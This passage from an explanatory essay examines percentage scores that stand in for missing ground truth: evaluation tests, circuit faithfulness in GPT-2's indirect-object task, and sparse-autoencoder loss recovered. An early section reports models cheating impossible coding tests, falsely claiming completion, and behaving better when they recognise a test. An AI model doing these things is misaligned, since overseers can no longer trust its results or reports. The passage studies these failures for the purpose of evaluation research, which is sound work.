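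A stronger reply is that researchers can test generalization on questions whose answers exist but are hidden from the overseer and the model. They would choose a method and predict how well it will do without using the answers, then check the answers only at the end. The blog experiment came close to this. Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend two sources of such tests: tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and research projects whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much success on these tests would prove.

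If an overseer's predictions kept coming true on hidden-answer tasks across many fields, that would be good evidence about similar tasks, and the view that nobody can judge progress without labels would become hard to defend. But a method that succeeds on all of 30 such tasks could still fail on nearly 10% of tasks of the same kind. The available tasks are also a biased selection, because each is a problem that people have solved and checked. People may not be able to solve or check some of the problems that matter for superhuman systems.

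Hidden answers are also easier to find for questions of fact than for alignment. A scientific result eventually appears in a journal, but we may not learn whether a system would betray its users if it had the chance until it does.

### When the model can tell that someone is checking

Transfer from tests to the target setting also assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. A model can behave differently without planning to. Training rewards correct answers only where someone can check them, so it may teach a model to be careful on checkable tasks and merely convincing on others. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

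Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have also reported models writing in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they expressed this suspicion. The evidence is uneven, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it or mention one without changing its behaviour. Small clues may give a test away. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test", revealing the experiment's purpose to the model under study.

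A gap-closed fraction can be very misleading when no ground truth exists. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50% of all conversations before training. After training, it misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it recognizes as tests and 50% of the others. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 14%, so training appears to have closed 72% of the gap to perfect behaviour. But the model still misbehaves in 50% of conversations in real use, where there are no tests to recognize, so training has closed none of the gap there.

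Hidden-answer questions offer some protection, because the model can't tell a problem that people solved after its training from one that is still open. Tests of behaviour are harder to disguise, since a convincing chance to do serious damage is difficult to fake and dangerous to provide. Researchers can also examine the model's internals, which might reveal a difference that doesn't show in its behaviour under test. But Bowkis and colleagues count internal signals among the proxies too, so someone still has to judge how much of the model's behaviour those signals explain.

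## Faithfulness percentages for circuits found in neural networks

Researchers who study a model's internals may propose that a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections, produces a certain behaviour. To test this, they ablate everything else, replacing its activity with zeros, an average or values from another input. Faithfulness is a kind of gap-closed fraction that measures how closely the circuit's output then matches the full model's. The ceiling is whatever the full model does, right or wrong, so researchers can calculate the score without knowing the correct answers. They still lack ground truth about the mechanism, because nobody knows beforehand which components the model really uses.

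### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is John, the subject.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The team started from the model's output and worked backwards. They replaced a head's signal with its signal from a sentence with different names, and checked which later parts changed. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, whose main parts carry out three steps:

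1. Duplicate token heads detect that a name, John, has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads direct later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

Some of the other heads help detect the repetition. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers take over the copying if the regular name movers stop working.

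### Where the 87% comes from

A language model gives every candidate next word a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Mary's logit minus John's is the natural logarithm of Mary's probability divided by John's. GPT-2 small's average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues then ablated the heads outside the circuit. They avoided zeros, because later components may depend on a head's usual level of activity. Instead, they used each head's average activity over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 short of the full model's, or about 3.10:

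faithfulness = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87

The floor here is a logit difference of 0, where the model assigns both names equal probability. The percentage also depends on using a logarithmic scale. The circuit makes the right name about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, which is only 63% of the full model's ratio of 35.

A later version of the formula measures the floor instead of assuming that it is 0. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the score of an empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated:

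faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

The two formulas agree only if the empty circuit scores 0. If it scored 1, still favouring the right name, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of (3.10 − 1)/(3.56 − 1), or 82%. Researchers can also take the replacement values from a sentence in which the names have swapped roles. The empty circuit might then favour the wrong name as strongly as the model usually favours the right one. Its score would be −3.56, and a circuit score of 3.10 would give a faithfulness of 94%.

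### Completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. This shows a weakness of faithfulness as a measure. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed, either circuit alone would be 100% faithful, but an explanation that included only one would leave out half of the mechanism.

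They therefore added two tests. One is completeness, which requires the circuit to keep matching the full model when researchers remove the same heads from both. In the example of parallel circuits, removing every head in the known circuit leaves that circuit with nothing, while the full model still works. There were too many possible sets of heads to try them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between circuit and model, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, which is coincidentally also 87% of the full model's score.

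A circuit is minimal if every part of it matters. A head passes this test if its contribution becomes visible when some set of other heads is removed. All the heads passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The team also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, a gap of 3%, compared with 13% for the larger circuit. But removing heads at random easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the less complete explanation. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference, which offsets some of the loss from the other omissions.

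### One circuit, many percentages

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

| Choice | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Substantially higher |
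| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every word position instead of specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Test sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The original 87% came from ablating whole heads at specified positions by replacing their outputs with averages. But Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between components, so Miller and colleagues consider ablating those connections, or edges, at specified positions the best test of the hypothesis. With that method, the median score was well over 100%.

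The choice of ablation can also change the floor. In another task, a larger model names which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all the model's activity with averages makes it right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. Replacing the activity with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport makes it right 0% of the time, because those values contain a wrong answer.

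Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a toy model that other researchers had compiled from a short program, so its workings are known. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the signal with one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Replacing the signal with zeros erases the positions, so the circuit does need it. The model therefore has two "correct" circuits, one for each ablation. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used values from other inputs, but graded them against the circuit for zeros, and none found it perfectly. All three got perfect scores when they were graded against the circuit that matched their ablation.

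The indirect-object result has a similar limit. The averages keep the information that a name comes next, so the 87% covers the choice between Mary and John but not the prediction that the next word is a name.

### Scores above 100% and below 0

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the ablation removes heads that oppose the right name. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

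An average can hide both shortfalls and overshoots. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 100%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and the average of those percentages is 137.5%.

For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for the middle half of the sentences could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores arise when the full model rates the two names almost equally likely, which makes the denominator tiny, as it is for the Atari game Double Dunk. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average, because a circuit can match the model on average but not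 on many individual sentences.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

Even if everyone used the same ablation, a higher score might not identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, documenting a Python function and completing acronyms. Four automated search methods were run 30 times per task. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP trains a mask that switches connections off.

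Each pair consisted of two circuits of the same size, found by the same method for the same task. Faithfulness was how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Behaviour was how often, on 100 other prompts, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the year task, a valid answer. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on behaviour.

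| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The column headings show which ablation was used to measure faithfulness. The behaviour test always used values from other prompts, so it didn't measure the circuits in an undisturbed model either.

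Most of the individual errors behind the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points. Each prompt was run with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. A difference of two answers could easily reverse on new prompts, so some of these misrankings are probably noise. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly, since a tiny change in probability can flip an answer when two words are nearly tied.

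The errors from ablation with zeros are harder to dismiss because the average loss was 5.55 points, and nearly a quarter of the misranked pairs lost at least five. Geng and colleagues also found misranking without any search method, when they swapped some components of published circuits for others. In the year task, ablation with zeros misranked 53.4% of the resulting pairs, with an average loss of about 25 points.

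### Putting the original signals back

Geng and colleagues think part of the cause is what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation replaces those signals with ones the components wouldn't otherwise get. A circuit that happens to work well with the replacements can then score higher than one that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

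To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a difference in behaviour of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the ablated connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections on one set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the other set. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets.

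This supports the explanation, and the second set of prompts guards against selections that worked on the first only by luck. But 50 attempts give many chances of success, and the study had no matched random controls. A useful check would be to run the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If it reversed those just as often, the result would show only that the rankings are fragile.

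The strength of the evidence also depends on how much is restored. In 92 pairs, restoring a selection of about 80% of the groups of ablated connections worked, but this left little of the original ablation in place. The 60 pairs where restoring about 5% was enough are stronger evidence, because most of the ablation remained. Even in those pairs, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself.

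### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is meant to be a common standard. It fixes the prompts and replacement inputs and keeps a private test set. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The pretrained models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

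The benchmark scores search methods rather than single circuits. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. It then calculates two numbers:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it favours methods that find components that help with the task.
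- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, so it favours circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses.

If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at almost every size and another's have 0.7, both methods have a CMD of about 0.3, but the first has a CPR of 1.3 and the second has a CPR of 0.7. A method therefore gets a higher CPR when its circuits do the task better than the model they are supposed to explain.

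Both areas also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the connections determine half of the score, while those with up to 1% determine only a hundredth. Yet people have the best chance of understanding small circuits.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best search methods were those that estimate each component's importance and those that train a mask. They take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress. Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) covers a shared challenge built on it, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare a new way of estimating importance with existing ones on Llama 3.1.

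*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying components with strong negative effects. These methods include such components even in small circuits, which lowers the circuits' faithfulness and worsens the methods' CMD scores.

A shared ablation makes results comparable but doesn't prevent misranking. The benchmark uses logit differences and replacement values from other prompts. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness misranked 16.4% of pairs under a similar combination.

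### What the missing 13% could contain

The indirect-object circuit's missing 13% could mean several different things:

- The circuit might be 13% less confident than the model on every sentence, which would hardly matter.
- It might match the model perfectly on 87% of sentences and have no preference between the names on the rest.
- The omitted heads might have large effects that mostly cancel. If some add 1.50 to the logit difference and others subtract 1.04, leaving them all out costs only 0.46.

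The second possibility looks unlikely in this extreme form. A circuit with no preference on 13% of sentences would choose the wrong name on about half of them, but Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit agreed with the model on 99% of prompts, though they used a different ablation. The third is more plausible, because GPT-2 small does contain heads with opposing effects (the negative heads), and the worst cases in the completeness test show that heads outside the circuit can matter a lot.

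The 87% includes contributions from parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. GPT-2 small also has MLP layers, which process the information at each position. Nobody had explained their role in the task, but Wang and colleagues never ablated them when they tested the circuit. Knocking out all the MLP layers except the first makes the model unable to do the task.

The score also applies only to the kind of sentence tested. A component that acts only on rare inputs has no effect on ordinary ones, so a circuit could be 100% faithful on those without it. Researchers who want to use a circuit to argue that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour would have to measure faithfulness on inputs that trigger the behaviour, and they may not know what those are.

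### Different circuits with high scores

Different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour almost perfectly. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG 30 times on the indirect-object task and got 30 different circuits of the same size. On average, these circuits gave the model's answer 98% of the time. The 30 different circuits from the year task gave a valid answer 99.7% of the time.

The same happened in a small model that researchers had built around a known mechanism. The 30 circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the known mechanism. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a search has found the true mechanism, even in a model built around one.

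Geng and colleagues count two circuits as different if they differ in even one connection. The 30 circuits may therefore share the important connections and vary only in minor ones, in which case they support the same explanation. But if they imply different algorithms, researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

### Faithfulness as a necessary test

Measuring faithfulness is still useful for rejecting explanations with serious errors. If a circuit is supposed to produce a behaviour but can't do so alone, the explanation is probably missing something. When Geng and colleagues replaced a random 5% of the indirect-object circuit's connections with others, its average agreement with the model fell from 99% to 95%. Replacing 20% lowered it to 66%, and replacing 75% lowered it to 48%.

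However, a low score counts against a circuit only if the ablation matches the claim. In the same study, the published circuit for documenting Python functions gave the same answer as the model on only 34% of prompts. Miller and colleagues had found that when they ablated single connections, this circuit scored much better if they substituted averages rather than values from other prompts. They recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail its discoverers used, so a claim about particular connections and positions should be tested by ablating connections at those positions.

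Researchers can also use a circuit to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

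## How much of a model's behaviour sparse-autoencoder reconstructions preserve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses a network's activity in terms that people may find easier to interpret. To test an SAE, researchers replace the network's original activity with this reconstruction and measure how much of the network's performance remains. They often report the result as loss recovered, which is a fraction-of-gap-closed score. One SAE trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

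### How an SAE rewrites activity

At each position in a text, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and hope each one stands for something recognizable, such as cities or chemical elements.

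An SAE is a small network with two parts:

1. The encoder reads the list and gives every feature in the dictionary a strength. Most of the strengths are zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results.

Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to the original list while few features are active. Some training methods penalize each active feature, while others keep only a fixed number of the strongest ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used the second approach for an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

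Researchers can measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a language model's activations, but they can't check its dictionary of features against the ones the model uses, because nobody knows what those are.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

The simpler score is variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (SAE's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average activity)

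If guessing the average gives an error of 50 and the SAE's error is 10, the SAE explains 80% of the variance. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large collection of open SAEs, notes that this score doesn't measure how the errors affect the model's predictions. A small error may affect them more than a large one if it removes something later layers need and the large one falls on activity they hardly use.

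Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure the loss three times: with the model unchanged, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activity, and with zeros in its place. Then:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

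Any text supplies the correct next token, so this calculation needs no human labels.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced an earlier version of the measure, as part of a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour. An explanation here is a claim about which parts of the model matter and what information each part carries. The test replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. In that case, the loss should hardly change. Redwood set the floor at the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the model's outputs.

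*Causal scrubbing* describes the resulting percentage in its appendix as "not very meaningful as a fraction", and treats it as an aid to comparing losses. One problem is that the baseline, which counts as 0%, has a higher loss than uninformed guessing. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its loss is 0.20, and shuffling its answers across questions raises the loss to 1.52. A program that ignored the question and gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so it would recover 63% of the loss.

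Anthropic researchers used a similar fraction for SAEs in 2023, with zero ablation as the floor. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adopted their measure, and it became a standard way to compare SAEs.

### How zero ablation inflates the score

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 when a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction replaces the model's activations and to 12.0 when zeros replace them. The SAE recovers 8.8 of the 9.0 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 98%. If researchers replaced the activations with something less disruptive than zeros, such as their average, the loss might rise only to 5.0, and the same SAE would recover 1.8 of 2.0 points, or 90%. The reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss in both cases, but the unrecovered share grows from 2% to 10%.

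A loss of 12.0 is also worse than the loss from giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that loss is about 10.8, which would count as recovering 13% of the gap.

A more damaging replacement can get a better score. The post *sparse mlp distillation* replaces the MLP layers of a small model with sparser ones and scores them the same way. The first layer's replacement raised the loss by 0.11 and recovered 96% of the gap, while the third layer's raised it by only 0.08 but recovered 81%. The first scored higher because replacing that layer's output with zeros raised the loss from 1.13 to 3.72, compared with only 1.56 for the third layer.

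*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) predicts that the same distortion affects comparisons between different parts of a model. Zeroing out the residual stream, which carries information between layers, should do far more damage than removing one attention layer, so SAEs trained on the residual stream should score higher even when they harm the model more. The paper uses zero ablation for consistency with earlier work, but advises researchers to report the raw losses too.

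### 98% of the loss, 10% of the compute

Gao and colleagues report their SAE's score of 98.2% in a footnote. They argue that replacing the residual stream with zeros raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can score well. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

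The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable because text is not perfectly predictable. On the trend described in the first section, halving the avoidable part takes about 90 times as much compute, so cutting compute to a tenth raises that part by only about 43%.

The table applies this trend to an invented model with a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. Zero ablation raises the loss to 12.0. The last column treats each smaller model's loss as if it came from an SAE reconstruction.

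| Share of original compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1/10 | 2.13 | 98.7% |
| 1/100 | 2.31 | 96.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.57 | 94.3% |

A model trained with a thousandth of the compute would normally be far less capable, but its loss corresponds to a score of 94%. Most of the drop in loss from 12.0 to 2.0 comes from learning things that even a small model learns, such as grammar and common words, so the gains from more advanced abilities must fall within the last few percent.

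The compute figure also has limits. GPT-4 with one imperfect layer differs from a smaller model because it may keep knowledge that the smaller model never had and make mistakes that the smaller model wouldn't. Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at only one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, and left the rest of GPT-4 intact. Researchers can calculate the figure only if they know how loss depends on compute for similar models.

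A perfect score on either scale wouldn't show that people understand the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could use a separate feature for every possible state of the network. It would reconstruct the activity perfectly with one active feature at a time, but reveal nothing about the activity's structure.

### The unexplained remainder

Gao and colleagues found that their data fitted better if they assumed that some error would remain at any SAE size. This suggests that the missing percentage does not come only from features that the SAE had no room to learn, because larger SAEs would eventually remove that error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

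They found that a linear formula could predict, on average, about half of the SAE's error from the original activity, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, so some of it probably consists of features that a larger SAE would learn.

The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as SAEs grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. New SAEs were less accurate when trained on this part than when trained on the linear part, and their features were less interpretable. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones.

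If this pattern continues, larger dictionaries alone won't bring the score to 100%. Variance explained could be approaching a limit as it rises from 70% to 75% to 78%, though a researcher might expect it to keep rising. The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions, since it raised the loss in proportion to its size. The team reduced this part somewhat by using the output of SAEs from earlier layers, so a better method may remove more of it.

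Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. As Engels, Smith and Tegmark recount, Gurnee (2024) found that these errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real state of the model towards another. As with zero ablation, the result depended on the comparison used.

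### Replacing many layers at once

Most SAE scores describe one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP layers together and left the attention layers unchanged. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of copying existing activity. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They hoped the resulting replacement model would be easier to understand than the original.

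One team's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model built with it had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so they were harder than average. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

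The two figures differ partly because errors build up from layer to layer. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently had a 4% chance of spoiling the prediction, the models would agree about 50% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why good scores for single layers don't guarantee a good copy of the whole model.

Matching the top token is also a lenient test. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's network can reproduce the most likely words in its output, so a replacement could pass the test and still get the rest of the probabilities wrong.

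To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and add the transcoder's errors back in. The output then matches the original model's exactly. This 100% says nothing about the quality of the explanation, because the correction guarantees it. They therefore draw a graph of how features influence one another and the output, with the errors as separate nodes, and calculate two scores:

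- The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt, not from errors.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the prompt without starting at an error.

If the output depends on a chain of three steps, and each step gets 80% of its input from the step before and 20% from an error, the completeness score is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.80³, or 0.51. In one of the published graphs, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer chains, so errors can enter at more steps.

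Graphs small enough for people to read score lower. For another prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58.

None of these scores covers how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it answered B because a feature marked B as correct, but not what led the feature to do so. The replacement model may also reach the right output in a different way from the original. When the team altered features in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in subsequent layers.

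The failures may also be concentrated in the cases that matter most for safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, but the team couldn't trace why because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such a prompt is too unlike the transcoder's training data. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, so an average over ordinary text could overstate how well researchers understand the model's response to such prompts.

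### Do better reconstructions make SAEs more useful?

If loss recovered measures progress in understanding, SAEs with high scores should help people do things they couldn't do otherwise. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests. They compared SAE features with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the model's activity. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to handle new kinds of jailbreak better than a probe, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to rely on.

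The linear probes did better than the SAE classifiers and were almost perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, with a ROC AUC above 0.999. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples well. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

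The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction. Compared with probes trained on the original activity, their performance was 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered over 20 times as much on unfamiliar prompts, and a high average score can't rule out a loss of this kind.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with many more datasets. It tested SAE-based classifiers under difficult conditions and found that they didn't consistently beat simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that although newer SAE designs have improved reconstruction, reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. It also reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare them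 with.

After these results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They recommend that other researchers spend much less effort on improving reconstruction for a given number of active features, and more on finding out why SAEs fall short. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, since poor reconstruction always loses something, but an SAE may have an unhelpful dictionary even when it reconstructs well.

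### Other ways to score an SAE

Some researchers keep the fraction but change its floor. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activity with its average rather than with zeros, which can put a model in a state it never normally enters and so exaggerate the damage. Others use no floor. The main score in *Gemma Scope* is the rise in loss, which would be 0.2 in the earlier example under any ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) still uses zero ablation to calculate loss recovered.

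Gao and colleagues proposed several measures of the features themselves. They checked whether single features could detect 61 known properties of text, such as its language or sentiment, whether simple descriptions could predict when a feature is active, and whether removing a feature affected only a few possible next words. SAEs with larger dictionaries generally did better on all three. Letting more features be active at once improved results on the first and third measures but made the descriptions less accurate, so researchers who want one overall score have to decide how much each measure counts.

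Averages over features can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features detect particular pairs of words, while a small group of unreadable features does nearly all the reconstruction. This SAE would score high on both average interpretability and reconstruction, even though its readable features contribute little to the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues suggest weighting each feature by how often it is active, which would expose the problem.

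A more demanding test replaces the activity with values predicted from people's understanding of it. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), a language model read a written explanation of each feature and predicted how active the feature would be. The researchers then ran the original model with the predicted values. The loss rose about as much as it did with zeros, so the explanations recovered roughly none of the loss. The explanations may have been too vague, or the language model may have used them badly. In either case, the experiment shows that much of a high reconstruction score can depend on exact numbers that the written explanations don't capture.

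### The case for SAEs despite these results

Sam Marks, who has used SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, disputes what the DeepMind experiment shows. He argues that even an SAE that perfectly divided a model's activity into understandable concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the probe only has to classify, and relying on a few concepts may not help with that. He thinks the experiment mostly tested whether interpretable classifiers generalize better. Smith and colleagues partly agree and say they are no longer sure whether an ideal SAE should outperform a probe.

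The comparison also starts from a concept that people already have. SAEs learn without labels, so they may be better suited to finding things nobody thought to look for. In the DeepMind study, an SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, and the correction also helped the linear probes. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

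Marks sees more promise in cases where people know which concept a classifier should ignore but have no labelled data that isolates it. In one experiment, his team removed gender-related features from a classifier that predicted people's professions. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

Marks also doubts that an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model would be much more valuable than a rough one. He argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. Someone who wants help forming hypotheses can therefore accept a large unexplained remainder and test each hypothesis separately. He concedes that SAEs have disappointed people who hoped to list everything a model computes and check that none of it is dangerous. For them, recovering 98% of the loss is far from enough, because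 the dangerous computation could be in the other 2%.

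## Numerical partial results towards mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but haven't proved. A proof must cover every case, because a single exception would make the conjecture false. While they look for one, mathematicians often prove a weaker statement that contains a number, then try to improve the number. The value that the full conjecture implies is the ceiling, and it is known exactly. The results also contain no sampling error, so the only uncertainty about a gap-closed fraction is how to interpret it.

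### Prime gaps: from 70,000,000 towards 2

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 5 and 7 or 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. A weaker question is which gap between consecutive primes is the smallest that occurs infinitely often. If the conjecture is true, the answer is 2.

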